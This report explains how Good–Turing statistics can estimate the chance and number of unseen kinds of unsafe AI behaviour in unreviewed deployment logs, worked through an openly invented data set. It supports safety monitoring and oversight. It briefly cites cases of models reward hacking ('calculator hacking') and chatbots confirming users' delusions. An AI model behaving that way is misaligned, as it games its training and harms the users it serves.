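# Estimating how many kinds of unsafe behaviour a deployed AI model shows in sessions nobody reviews

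## The question, the records and a worked data set

Good–Turing estimation is a statistical method that uses the things that appear only once or twice in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed. Ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species a survey missed, and statisticians have used them to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote down. The developer of a deployed AI model has the same kind of problem. People hold millions of conversations with the model, and the developer checks a small share of them for unsafe behaviour. Some kinds of unsafe behaviour turn up hundreds of times, others a handful of times, and many exactly once. Further kinds have probably occurred in the conversations that nobody checked. How much can the developer infer about those from the counts, and can the counts be used to put an upper limit on how many there are?

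Nobody appears to have published a study applying the method to unsafe behaviour in a language model's production logs, the records a developer keeps of real use. Two recent papers apply Good–Turing reasoning to related problems. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) measures how much of a machine-learning system's working environment its data cover too thinly, and tests the approach on sensor systems. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) considers facts that occur once in a model's training data. Neither counts behaviours in logs, so the case for using the method there rests on statistical theory and on tests in other fields.

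### What a developer sees

A session is one conversation between a user and the model, or one agent run, in which the model carries out a task for the user over many steps. Reviewed sessions are those that a person or a grading model has checked for unsafe behaviour. Many more sessions are logged but never read. Others leave no record of their content, because the developer has agreed with the customer not to keep any. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one such agreement. Logged sessions also expire. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, so most unread sessions can no longer be reviewed a few months later.

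People cannot read every conversation by hand. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) lists the obstacles at Anthropic. Users sent millions of messages a day, many contained private matters, and the reading is repetitive and sometimes distressing. The study used AI models to do the reading instead, and later studies have done the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. The models rated 0.076% of them as having a severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality, for example because the chatbot had confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with an assumed 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. ChatGPT alone had close to a billion weekly users by the middle of 2026, according to The Next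 Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), so even 1.5 million conversations are a small fraction of the total.

A session counts as reviewed only if the check was open-ended enough to recognise a new kind of unsafe behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, automated safety systems assess the data that Anthropic retains from its most capable models. But a system built to flag particular kinds of harmful content can miss kinds that nobody has named, which are the ones this report aims to estimate.

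In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) use an audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, then separately use fixed graders to measure the rate of each known kind. Their example of a new kind is "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, a form of reward hacking (earning a high score in training by means the designers did not intend). The graders later found it in about 35 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, so misbehaviour that surprises a developer is not necessarily rare.

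Even a perfect reviewer can miss a rare kind of behaviour, because the reviewed sessions may contain no examples of it. If a kind occurs in a fraction p of sessions, a random sample of n sessions contains no example of it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np). A review of a million randomly chosen sessions therefore has a 37% chance of missing a kind that occurs once per million sessions, and a 90% chance of missing one that occurs once per ten million. Yet a further 99 million sessions would contain, on average, about 99 cases of the first kind and ten of the second.

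### Butterflies and ciphers

The statistics began in the early 1940s, when the British naturalist Alexander Corbet, back from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return expedition might find (Eriksson, 2026, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*). Corbet's table, published in Fisher, Corbet and Williams (1943), *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*, covers 620 species. He had one specimen of 118 species, two of 74 and three of 44. Fisher proposed a formula for the whole sequence, in which the number of species with r specimens is the number with one specimen times x^(r−1)/r, where x is a constant a little below 1. With x at 0.997, the formula gives 135, 67 and 45 species with one, two and three specimens, compared with Corbet's 118, 74 and 44.

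Corbet stopped collecting a species once he had 24 specimens of it. A safety team does the same thing if it stops writing up a familiar failure after the first couple of dozen cases. Either way, the low counts stay accurate, but the high counts no longer show how common the species or failure was. The low counts matter most for estimating what remains unseen.

Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good met the problem again at Bletchley Park, the British wartime code-breaking centre, where they needed probabilities for items that had appeared rarely or never in the intercepted material. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) describes Good's 1953 paper, *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, as a report on that collaboration. In the paper, Good credits Turing with the central formula, which implies that the chance of a new species at the next draw is about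 the number of species seen once divided by the sample size.

Unlike Fisher's approach, Good's assumes almost nothing about how common the various species are. Good wanted this because a formula can fit the observed counts well and still be quite wrong about other features of the population. His example was Fisher's own fit to a collection of moths, which gave a poor value for a standard measure of how unevenly individuals are spread among species. He was also careful about the number of species that the sample had missed altogether, writing that "we shall not for the most part attempt to estimate it." Much of the difficulty in applying his method to AI models comes from trying to estimate that number.

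### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A kind of behaviour is a category of unsafe conduct that reviewers treat as one thing, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. It takes the place of a species. The other quantities are these:

- n is the number of sessions in the reviewed sample, and m the number of other sessions about which the developer wants to know something.
- t, the extrapolation factor, is m/n.
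- S is the number of kinds that reviewers saw at least once.
- f_r, the frequency of frequencies, is the number of kinds they saw exactly r times. A kind seen once is a singleton, so f_1 is the number of singletons.
- The missing mass is the probability that the next session shows a kind absent from the reviewed sample.
- The unseen kinds are those the model can show that are absent from the reviewed sample. This is a count, where the missing mass is a probability.

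The whole method depends on f_1, the number of singletons, which is easily distorted. Clio, for instance, discards any cluster of conversations that comes from too few accounts, to protect privacy. If each cluster stood for one kind of behaviour, that rule would remove the singletons before an analyst saw them.

A developer can ask how likely the next session is to show a new kind of unsafe behaviour, how many new kinds the next m sessions will show, or how many kinds there are in total. Eriksson treats these as one problem, comparing them to return expeditions that catch a single butterfly, last an ordinary length of time, or never end. He finds that people confuse the last two questions, which he phrases as "how much will we discover?" and "how much could one discover?" In software, these correspond to the number of bugs users will run into over some period and the number of bugs in the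 code.

Two models with the same missing mass can have very different numbers of unseen kinds. For example, models A and B each have a missing mass of one in 100,000 after a review of a million sessions, so the next session is equally likely to show something new in either model. Model A has 20 unseen kinds, each with a probability of one in two million per session. Model B has 1,000 unseen kinds, each with a probability of one in 100 million. Over 99 million more sessions, model A will almost certainly show all 20 of its unseen kinds, and model B will show about 630 of its 1,000.

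So even an accurate estimate of the missing mass can leave the number of unseen kinds very uncertain. The total number of kinds is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, because a kind that would appear once in a trillion sessions adds as much to it as one that appears every day. It may also be the least useful to a developer, who has more reason to care about what the model will do in the sessions it runs.

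### Independent draws from fixed probabilities

The methods assume that sessions are independent draws and that each kind of behaviour has a fixed probability of appearing in a session, which is the same for reviewed and unreviewed sessions. They don't require knowing these probabilities or how many kinds of behaviour there are. A session with no unsafe behaviour is treated as one more possible outcome, and it is by far the most common.

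This assumption is plainly false as a description of how people use a chatbot. Users copy each other's prompts, one customer's software may run the same task ten thousand times, and the developer keeps changing the model. But if the developer picks the reviewed sessions at random from a fixed log, each kind's probability is just the share of sessions in that log that show it, and the picks are very nearly independent however much the sessions resemble one another. They are not exactly independent, since no session is picked twice, but with a sample of 1% the difference is negligible. The reviewed sessions are therefore a sound basis for inferences about the rest of the log.

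Random selection does not make the reviewed sessions representative of sessions outside the log, such as next month's or those of a customer whose traffic the developer never stores. It also does not justify treating sessions as independent if the developer picks whole accounts or whole days and reviews everything in them. Eriksson makes the corresponding point about butterflies. Those caught in the same spot on the same day tend to belong to the same few species, so it is more plausible to treat the days as independent than the specimens.

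### The invented data set

The data set below is invented, with round totals and a plausible shape. A developer has logged 100 million sessions and picks one million of them at random for review. Reviewers find unsafe behaviour in 2,000 of the million. Each of those 2,000 sessions shows exactly one kind, and the reviewers make no mistakes.

| Times seen (r) | Number of kinds (f_r) | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
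| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 11 | 33 |
| 4 | 7 | 28 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 14, 19, 27, 41, 66, 110, 230, 400 and 800 | 9 (one each) | 1,707 |
| Total | 126 | 2,000 |

Here n is 1,000,000, m is 99,000,000, t is 99 and S is 126. The three most common kinds account for 1,430 of the 2,000 unsafe sessions, or 72%. The 60 singletons account for only 3% of the unsafe sessions but nearly half of the 126 kinds.

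Most of these kinds are rarer than any that current studies of real traffic are designed to detect. Williams and colleagues put their detection threshold for a new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT traffic at about 0.003%, which equals about 30 cases in a million sessions. Of the 126 invented kinds, 120 are rarer than that. A kind just under the threshold could still occur nearly 3,000 times in the full 100 million sessions.

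Singletons make up 48% of the kinds in the invented data set, against 19% of Corbet's butterfly species and 15% of the species in a moth collection that Fisher and colleagues analysed in the same paper (35 species out of 240, from 15,609 moths). A high share of singletons suggests that many kinds remain undiscovered. No developer has published such a table, so it is unknown whether real unsafe behaviour looks more like the invented data or the moth collection.

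## How behaviours seen once estimate the chance of a new one

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is f_1/n, the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions reviewed. In the invented data set, it is 60 in a million. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang recount in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) that Turing had a simple argument for why a count of kinds the reviewers saw can estimate the probability of kinds they missed, but Good forgot the details and published a different justification. There are now two short derivations.

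### Leaving out one session at a time

Suppose the reviewers set aside one of their million sessions to stand in for the next session, and treat the other 999,999 as the sample. The session they set aside shows a new kind of behaviour only if no other session shows that kind, so the kind must be a singleton. If the reviewers repeat this for every session in turn, they find a new kind 60 times in a million.

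Hsu (2025) gives this derivation in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* and notes a small mismatch. Each trial uses only n − 1 sessions, so f_1/n is exactly right on average for a sample of that size, not for the full sample of n. The derivation requires only that every order of the sessions is equally likely, so it still works when the developer never picks the same session twice.

Leaving one session out also helps when the boundaries between kinds are blurred. Reviewers can check whether the session they set aside closely resembles any other session, instead of whether it shows the same kind of behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mean squared error is still at most of order 1/n, for any definition of resemblance that the reviewers fix in advance. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*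 (Yi, 2026) proves a similar result for sessions that resemble a kind seen exactly k times.

### The same formula from averages

The second derivation starts from the probabilities. A kind with probability p turns up exactly once in n sessions with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), because any of the n sessions can be the one that shows it and the other n − 1 must not. Adding this up over all kinds gives the average value of f_1. After division by n, each kind contributes p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is its probability times the chance that n − 1 sessions all miss it. So, writing E for an average over all possible samples and Σ for a sum over kinds:

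E[f_1]/n = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1) = E[missing mass after n − 1 sessions]

Each kind of behaviour adds the same amount, on average, to the missing mass as to f_1/n, so the estimate doesn't require knowing the probabilities or how many kinds there are. For example, a kind that occurs once in ten million sessions has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a million sessions. It then adds 0.1 per million to the missing mass, or 0.09 per million on average. It has about a 9% chance of appearing exactly once, and it then adds 1 per million to f_1/n, which also averages 0.09 per million. A kind that occurs once in ten thousand sessions adds practically nothing to either quantity.

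The one-session mismatch biases the estimate only slightly. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites a proof that the bias is at most 1/n. In the invented data, it is about 2f_2/n², or 0.00004 per million.

The same reasoning also corrects the estimated probabilities of kinds that reviewers did see. All the kinds seen exactly r times have a combined probability of about (r + 1)f_(r+1)/n. Reviewers saw 20 kinds twice, so the 60 singletons have a combined probability of about 2 × 20 in a million, or 40 per million, compared with 60 per million in the sample. On average, then, a singleton's probability is about a third lower than its frequency in the sample. At higher counts the f_r are small and uneven, so the corrections are erratic unless the analyst smooths the f_r first.

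The link between singletons and missing mass also underlies a theory of why language models state falsehoods. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala treat the training data as the sample and facts as the kinds. They consider facts such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from other facts. The share of training facts that appear only once then estimates how much is missing from the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after pretraining. This is a lower limit on one known kind of error, so it does not help to find unknown kinds in a log.

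### Sessions, not kinds

If the missing mass is 60 per million, about 5,940 of the 99 million unreviewed sessions should show a kind of unsafe behaviour not seen in the sample. That is about 3% of the 198,000 or so unsafe sessions expected among those unreviewed.

The figure of 5,940 counts sessions. As with models A and B, the number of unseen kinds behind them could be small or large.

### The usual margin of error

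The estimate can be off because the number of singletons varies by chance, and so does the missing mass, which depends on which kinds the sample missed. Chang and colleagues give the standard estimate of the combined effect, in which the error multiplied by n has a variance of about f_1 + 2f_2. Here that is 60 + 40 = 100, so the standard deviation is 10. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard deviations either side of 60, or about 40 to 80 per million. At that rate, roughly 4,000 to 7,900 of the unreviewed sessions show a new kind.

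That interval assumes that the error roughly follows a bell curve, an assumption that fails when there are very few singletons. Chang and colleagues tested the interval on 5,000 simulated samples for each setting. They suggest using it only when the estimated standard deviation is at least 2, and otherwise using an interval based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The estimated standard deviation for the invented data is well above 2.

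Their intervals did less well on real data. They took the tweets of the singer Ariana Grande and the comedian Jimmy Fallon, randomly split each person's into two parts, and used one part to predict the other. The intervals mostly worked for words that had already appeared in the first part, but the second part contained more new words than the interval for the missing mass allowed. They suspect the cause is topics that come up in a single tweet and never again. A word that someone uses twice in one tweet and nowhere else is not a singleton, so it isn't counted in f_1 even though it was found just as much by chance.

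### Guarantees for any distribution

A safety team might prefer a margin of error that holds however common or rare each kind of behaviour is. McAllester and Schapire proved the first such guarantee in 2000. For a million sessions and 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of 0.105, more than 1,700 times the estimate of 0.00006. Chang and colleagues call the result historically important but of no practical use.

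Rajaraman and colleagues later calculated the estimate's worst-case error almost exactly. In large samples, its mean squared error is at most about 0.618/n for any distribution. With a million sessions, the typical (root-mean-square) error is then at most 0.0008. Chebyshev's inequality, which converts a mean squared error into a margin without further assumptions, gives a 95% margin of 0.0035, nearly sixty times the estimate. A better estimator would not help much, because Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least about 0.25/n, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.0005 for a million sessions.

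These guarantees are loose because they also have to cover logs very unlike a real one. The estimate does close to its worst when there are about 1.17n equally likely outcomes. In a review of a million sessions, that would mean 1.17 million equally common kinds of behaviour. In the invented log, by contrast, 99.8% of sessions have the same outcome, which is no unsafe behaviour.

The developer can use this by applying the guarantee to the 2,000 unsafe sessions alone, which are a random sample of all the unsafe sessions in the log. The estimated share that shows a new kind is 60/2,000, or 3%, and the typical error is at most 1.8 percentage points. Only 0.2% of sessions are unsafe, so this is an error of 35 per million sessions, about 22 times smaller than before. The 95% margin falls from about 3,500 per million to about 160. (This leaves out the uncertainty about the 0.2% itself, which is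 comparatively small.)

Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, derive a different guarantee, an interval for the chance of a new behaviour that is narrower when the sample contains few distinct outcomes. The invented sample contains only 127, counting "nothing unsafe" as one, and their 95% interval runs from zero to about 410 per million.

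| Method, at 95% confidence | Upper limit per million sessions | Upper limit in the 99 million unreviewed sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve approximation | 80 | 7,900 |
| Worst-case error, unsafe sessions alone | 220 | 21,500 |
| Favaro and Naulet | 410 | 41,000 |
| Worst-case error, all sessions | 3,600 | 354,000 |
| McAllester and Schapire | 105,000 | 10 million |

The counts can therefore give an upper limit on the chance of meeting a new kind while assuming little beyond random selection. The tightest guaranteed limit is less than four times the estimate. I still expect the true chance to be nearer the value in the first row, because the guarantees also cover distributions that are unlikely to arise.

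Restricting the calculation to unsafe sessions requires the developer to have decided what counts as unsafe before looking at the sample. Feldman and colleagues extend a 2003 result of McAllester and Ortiz to show that the error is then of order 1/√n, where n is the number of sessions reviewed. If the sample also shapes the definition, the estimate can fail. In an extreme case, reviewers might label as unsafe exactly the oddities they saw once. The estimate would then be f_1/n, but the true missing mass would be zero, because no other kinds would count as unsafe.

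In an open-ended review, reviewers may not decide whether a behaviour is unsafe until they see it, so the definition of unsafe behaviour may depend on the sample. Feldman and colleagues show that the harm is limited if the definition depends only weakly on the sample, or if it comes from a sufficiently simple family of possible definitions. Writing a general standard before the review would help meet both conditions.

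### Why no estimator works for every distribution

The limits above concern absolute error, the difference between the estimate and the truth. A developer may care more about relative error, for example whether the estimate is within 20% of the truth. No estimator can guarantee that for every distribution.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, give an example. Suppose we sample n sessions from each of two models, and the total probability of unsafe behaviour per session is 1/n² in one and 1/(100n²) in the other. If n is a million, these probabilities are one in a trillion and one in a hundred trillion, so both samples will almost certainly contain nothing unsafe. Any estimator must then give the same answer for both models, although the true values differ by a factor of 100.

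In that example the probabilities shrink as the sample grows. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that even when a single model's probabilities are fixed, every estimator has some distribution on which its relative error does not converge to zero. They start with kinds that are each half as common as the one before. They then split every kind after the first into a pair, one with a quarter of the original probability and one with three quarters, in an unknown order. Sometimes a sample will contain the first member of a pair and everything before it, but nothing after it. If the second member has the bigger share, the missing mass is then 7/5 of what it would be if the first did. The sample looks the same either way, so an estimator that is right in one case is wrong in the other. Such samples keep occurring, with at least a fixed probability, at larger and larger sample sizes.

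The theorem is less damaging in practice than it may sound, because the error it establishes is only one part in 10,000, with a probability of one in 10,000. The authors did not try to improve these figures. Favaro and Naulet prove that the error can be much larger at any one sample size. For any estimator and any chosen level below 100%, some distribution makes the relative error exceed that level with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. But that distribution can be different for each sample size, as in the first example.

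The estimate can be accurate in relative terms if there are enough rare kinds of behaviour. If instead each kind is half as common as the one before, a sample contains on average about 1.4 kinds seen once, whether it has a thousand sessions or a billion. An estimate based on one or two such kinds can easily be off by a factor of two, and reviewing more sessions does not reduce this relative error.

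A distribution is heavy-tailed when rare kinds are numerous enough to account for a substantial share of the rare events, as when probabilities follow a power law. The number of singletons then keeps growing with the sample, and its chance variation becomes relatively small. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, prove that for such distributions the ratio of f_1/n to the true missing mass approaches 1.

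So the estimate's relative error is smallest when a model has many rare failures. With the 60 singletons in the invented data, the relative standard error is 17%. Reducing that to 5% would take about 670 singletons, if f_2 stayed at a third of f_1. Nobody knows whether unsafe behaviour in real logs has a heavy tail.

### When no kind appears exactly once

If f_1 is zero, the estimate is zero, and if f_2 is also zero, the bell-curve interval shrinks to zero too, which is misleading. The Poisson interval of Chang and colleagues is better here, and runs from zero to about 3.7/n. For a million sessions, the upper end is 3.7 per million, or about 370 of the 99 million unreviewed sessions. This interval is approximate, but it reasonably reflects the developer's evidence that sessions with new kinds of behaviour are probably rare.

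A result of zero does not show that there are no new kinds. Suppose a model has 1,000 unseen kinds, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in any given session. A review of a million sessions has a 37% chance of finding none of them, yet about 94 of them would appear in the next 99 million sessions. The developer also cannot use a result of zero to tell a one-in-a-trillion risk from a one-in-a-hundred-trillion risk, as Mossel and Ohannessian's example shows.

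### When a session shows several kinds

In the invented data, each unsafe session shows only one kind of behaviour, but a long agent run could show several. The derivation from averages still works because it treats each kind separately. However, f_1/n then estimates the average number of new kinds in the next session, which can be larger than the probability that the session shows any new kind.

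To estimate the chance that the next session shows something new, the developer should again leave out one session at a time and count the sessions that contain at least one singleton. If the 60 singletons were spread over only 45 sessions, the estimated chance would be 45 per million, so about 4,460 of the unreviewed sessions would show something new. Those sessions would contain about 5,940 appearances of new kinds, because some would contain more than one.

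### Newer estimators

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that f_1/n is the first term of a longer formula, which subtracts a term in f_2, adds one in f_3 and so on. The full formula has almost no bias, but the bias of f_1/n is already tiny, and in their tests the two had about the same mean squared error.

For each sample, they then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the best, to search for a formula with a low estimated mean squared error. On six artificial distributions with 100 classes each, the formulas it found had on average 76% to 87% of Good–Turing's mean squared error, depending on the sample size. Reducing the mean squared error to 80% of Good–Turing's makes the typical error about 11% smaller. If that gain carried over to the invented data, the interval of 4,000 to 7,900 sessions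 would narrow to about 4,200 to 7,700.

The gain may well not carry over. It shrank as samples grew, both in those tests and in a test on how often each character appears in Shakespeare's plays. In the Shakespeare test, the mean squared error was 29% lower than Good–Turing's with 100 observations, but only 2% lower with 500. The search also depends on an initial estimate of the unknown distribution, which is made using Good–Turing itself, and a formula tuned to one distribution can do much worse on another. Lee and Böhme did not test it on anything like a million observations with a few dozen singletons.

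*Besting Good–Turing* instead aims to estimate the probability of every outcome at once. Its method finds the spread of probabilities that makes the observed counts most likely and uses it to correct each count. The paper measures how far an estimator falls short of an ideal one that is given the full list of probabilities but not which outcome each belongs to. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the worst-case shortfall is about n^(−2/3) for the new method and at least n^(−1/2) for a common version of Good–Turing. The new method also did better in experiments on word frequencies and US census surnames, but Good–Turing did better on small samples from power-law distributions.

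The method needs a complete list of possible outcomes, including those with a count of zero. This is a drawback for a developer, who is trying to find out, among other things, how long that list is.

One of the paper's experiments applied the spread of word probabilities learned from the whole of *Hamlet* to 20% samples of the other 38 plays. This beat Good–Turing on 32 of them, but the spread did not carry over to *The Lord of the Rings*. Similarly, a thorough review of one model might improve the estimates for its successor, provided the two fail in similar ways.

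## What smoothing on a log–log plot adds

Smoothing makes the Good–Turing corrections to the probabilities of known kinds of behaviour less erratic. It does not change the missing mass or estimate the number of unseen kinds, although a straight line through the counts may look as if it could be extended to give that number.

The corrected count, written r*, is the number of times that a kind seen r times would have appeared, on average, if the sample had been perfectly representative. The formula is

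r* = (r + 1) f_(r+1) / f_r

For a singleton in the invented data it gives 2 × 20/60 = 0.67, the same reduction of a third as before.

The formula needs the average value of each f_r over all possible samples, but the developer has only one sample. That matters little for the 60 singletons, because their number would typically vary by about 13% between samples. But only three kinds appeared seven times, and a count of three typically varies by more than half. The formula gives corrected counts of 8 for kinds seen seven times, 6 for kinds seen eight times and 10 for kinds seen nine times. It gives zero for kinds seen ten times, because no kind appeared eleven times. Only nine of the 790 possible counts from 11 to 800 occur, and in each case no kind has the next count up, so the formula gives zero for those too, including the most common behaviour in the log.

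### Simple Good–Turing step by step

In 1953, Good suggested several ways of smoothing the f_r, some of them laborious. *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears* (Gale and Sampson, 1995) describes a simpler method, called Simple Good–Turing, that uses a straight line. Gale and Sampson developed it for linguists, and their main example comes from recorded speech, where the "species" are patterns of consonants and weak vowels between two full vowels. Among 30,902 examples, 120 patterns occurred once, 40 twice and 24 three times. At higher counts the numbers were erratic: 13 patterns occurred four times, 15 five times, 5 six times and 11 seven times. No pattern occurred eleven times, so the raw formula again gives zero for a pattern seen ten times.

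The method begins by averaging each f_r with the zeros around it. If r′ and r″ are the nearest lower and higher counts that occur in the data, the averaged value is

Z_r = 2f_r / (r″ − r′)

At low counts this changes nothing. The neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3, so its f_r of 20 becomes 2 × 20/2, which is still 20. In the invented data one kind appeared 41 times, and the nearest counts on either side are 27 and 66, so its f_r of 1 becomes 2/39, or about 0.05. The highest count, 800, has no upper neighbour, so the analyst assumes one at 1,200, as far above 800 as the lower neighbour is below it, which gives a Z of 0.0025.

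The next step is to plot the logarithm of Z_r against the logarithm of r and fit a straight line by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. For the invented data, the slope is about −1.67. The fitted value, S(r), is about 51.5 divided by r^1.67, so it falls by a factor of about 3.2 whenever r doubles. Without the averaging, the slope would be −0.53, because a kind cannot appear in the table less than once, so the points for common kinds all lie along f_r = 1 and make the line less steep.

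The analyst then puts S(r) in place of f_r in the formula for the corrected count. Writing b for the slope, the result simplifies to

r* = r(1 + 1/r)^(b+1)

The height of the line cancels out and only the slope matters. For a singleton, r* is 2^(−0.67), or 0.63.

At the lowest counts the raw f_r may be more accurate than the line, so the method includes a rule for switching between them. Starting from r = 1, the analyst keeps the raw corrected count for as long as it differs significantly from the line's. At the first r where it doesn't, the analyst switches to the line and stays with it for all higher counts. The variance of the raw corrected count is about

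(r + 1)² × f_(r+1)/f_r² × (1 + f_(r+1)/f_r)

Gale, in *Good-Turing Smoothing Without Tears*, sets the threshold for a significant difference at 1.65 standard deviations. Gale and Sampson recommend 1.96, the conventional 5% level, but mention in a note that they used 1.65 in their own tests. Sampson's program, *Simple Good-Turing Frequency Estimator* (Sampson, 1995), is set to 1.96, with a comment that 1.65 may suit some data better. It also switches to the line at the first gap in the counts, whatever the threshold.

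In the invented data, the two corrected counts for singletons differ by 0.04, which is well below the standard deviation of 0.17, so the analyst uses the line from the start under either threshold.

| Times seen (r) | f_r | Averaged (Z_r) | Raw corrected count | Corrected count from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 2.55 | 2.48 |
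| 7 | 3 | 3 | 8.00 | 6.40 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 6.00 | 7.40 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 10.00 | 8.39 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 9.39 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 40.3 |
| 800 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 799.3 |

Finally, the analyst rescales the corrected counts so that the probabilities add up to one. The missing mass accounts for 60 of the 2,000 unsafe sessions, which leaves 1,940 for the kinds already seen. Their corrected counts add up to about 1,942, so the analyst multiplies each by 0.999.

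All of this uses only the unsafe sessions. Counting "nothing unsafe" as one more kind, seen 998,000 times, would add a point far to the right of the others and change the slope to about −1.49.

The corrected counts are useful for forecasting known but rare behaviours. At its raw frequency, a kind seen once in the review would appear about 99 times in the 99 million unreviewed sessions, but the corrected forecast is 62. For all 60 such kinds together, the forecast falls from 5,940 sessions to about 3,700. The figure of 62 is an average, and some of these kinds may be many times rarer or more common.

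### Why the slope must be below −1

Corrected counts should be lower than the observed ones, because some probability has to be left for unseen kinds. In the formula for the line, 1 + 1/r is greater than 1, so r* is less than r only if the exponent b + 1 is negative, which requires a slope b below −1. At a slope of −1, every corrected count equals the observed count, and no probability is left for unseen kinds. At the slope of −0.53 obtained without the averaging, a singleton's corrected count would be 1.39, implying that behaviours seen once are typically more common than they look.

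Gale gives this derivation and concludes that the method does not apply if the slope is above −1. The 1995 article says, less carefully, that any downward-sloping line will do. Sampson's program doesn't check the slope or whether the points lie near a straight line, so the user has to check both.

With a slope below −1, the proportional correction also shrinks as r grows. It should, because a larger count is a more reliable guide to a kind's frequency. With a slope of −1.67, the correction takes about 37% off a count of one, 6% off a count of ten and less than 0.1% off a count of 800.

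### What the line leaves unchanged

Simple Good–Turing calculates the missing mass from the raw number of singletons, as f_1/n, and Sampson's program does this before fitting the line. It uses the raw count because f_1 is usually the largest of the f_r and the least affected by chance. The line passes through 51.5 at r = 1, so using it would give a missing mass of about 51 per million instead of 60. That estimate would depend on the line's slope, which depends partly on how often the most common behaviours occur.

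Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014), in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, compared smoothing rules on five simulated samples of 1,000 observations from a power law. They estimated the combined probability of all the kinds seen exactly r times, for every r from zero up. Simple Good–Turing reduced the total squared error from about 0.35 for the raw estimates to between 0.0007 and 0.0018. But it left the five estimates of the missing mass (the r = 0 case) unchanged. These ranged from 0.087 to 0.108, while the true values were between 0.092 and 0.100.

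They also tried Good's Poisson-based rule, which does smooth the number of singletons. It put the missing mass at 0.0006 to 0.0016, roughly 60 to 160 times too low. The unsmoothed estimate was nearly right, so smoothing with a poorly chosen curve can make an estimate much worse.

The analyst also cannot use the line to estimate f_0, the number of unseen kinds, because those kinds have r = 0 and zero has no logarithm. As the line extends to the left, it rises without limit and never reaches r = 0. The formula for corrected counts does not help, because at r = 0 it becomes f_1/f_0, which requires already knowing f_0.

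Gale and Sampson say that Good–Turing techniques do not estimate the number of unseen species, and refer readers to other methods. One of these, developed from work that Good published with G. H. Toulmin in 1956, has a confusingly similar name. *UCS* (2026), which deals with choosing examples for a language model's prompt, uses a "Smoothed Good–Turing" estimator, also abbreviated SGT. This estimator predicts how many new types a larger sample would contain, and does not use a line on a log–log plot.

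An analyst who can list the unseen kinds in advance can divide the missing mass among them. Gale and Sampson did this for noun phrases in a body of American English, classifying each phrase by six grammatical features. This scheme allowed 1,944 types, of which only 74 appeared among 34,204 noun phrases. They estimated each unseen type's share of the missing mass by multiplying the frequencies of its features. A safety team could similarly classify behaviours, for example by type of task and type of harm. This would help the team rank combinations that nobody has yet observed, but not find a behaviour that fits none of the categories.

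### Open and closed lists

The corrected count for a singleton gives some indication of whether a review has found most of the kinds there are. Gale used it to study Chinese nouns that can take the plural suffix *men*. Colleagues writing software to divide Chinese text into words wanted to know whether these nouns formed a closed list, which they could put in the dictionary, or an open one. A sample contained 6,551 examples of 683 different nouns with the suffix. Of these nouns, 268 appeared once and 112 twice.

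If a list is closed and the sample is large, most items will have turned up several times. There will then be few items seen once compared with items seen twice, and the corrected count for an item seen once will be above 1. For the Chinese nouns it was 2 × 112/268 = 0.84, so Gale concluded that the list was either open or considerably longer than the 683 nouns already found.

He called the figure "convincingly less than unity", which seems a little strong, because his own variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.09, which puts 0.84 about 1.7 standard deviations below 1. He also noticed that the raw corrected counts for nouns seen once or twice were significantly higher than those from the line. This points the other way, and is a hint that the list might not be entirely open-ended.

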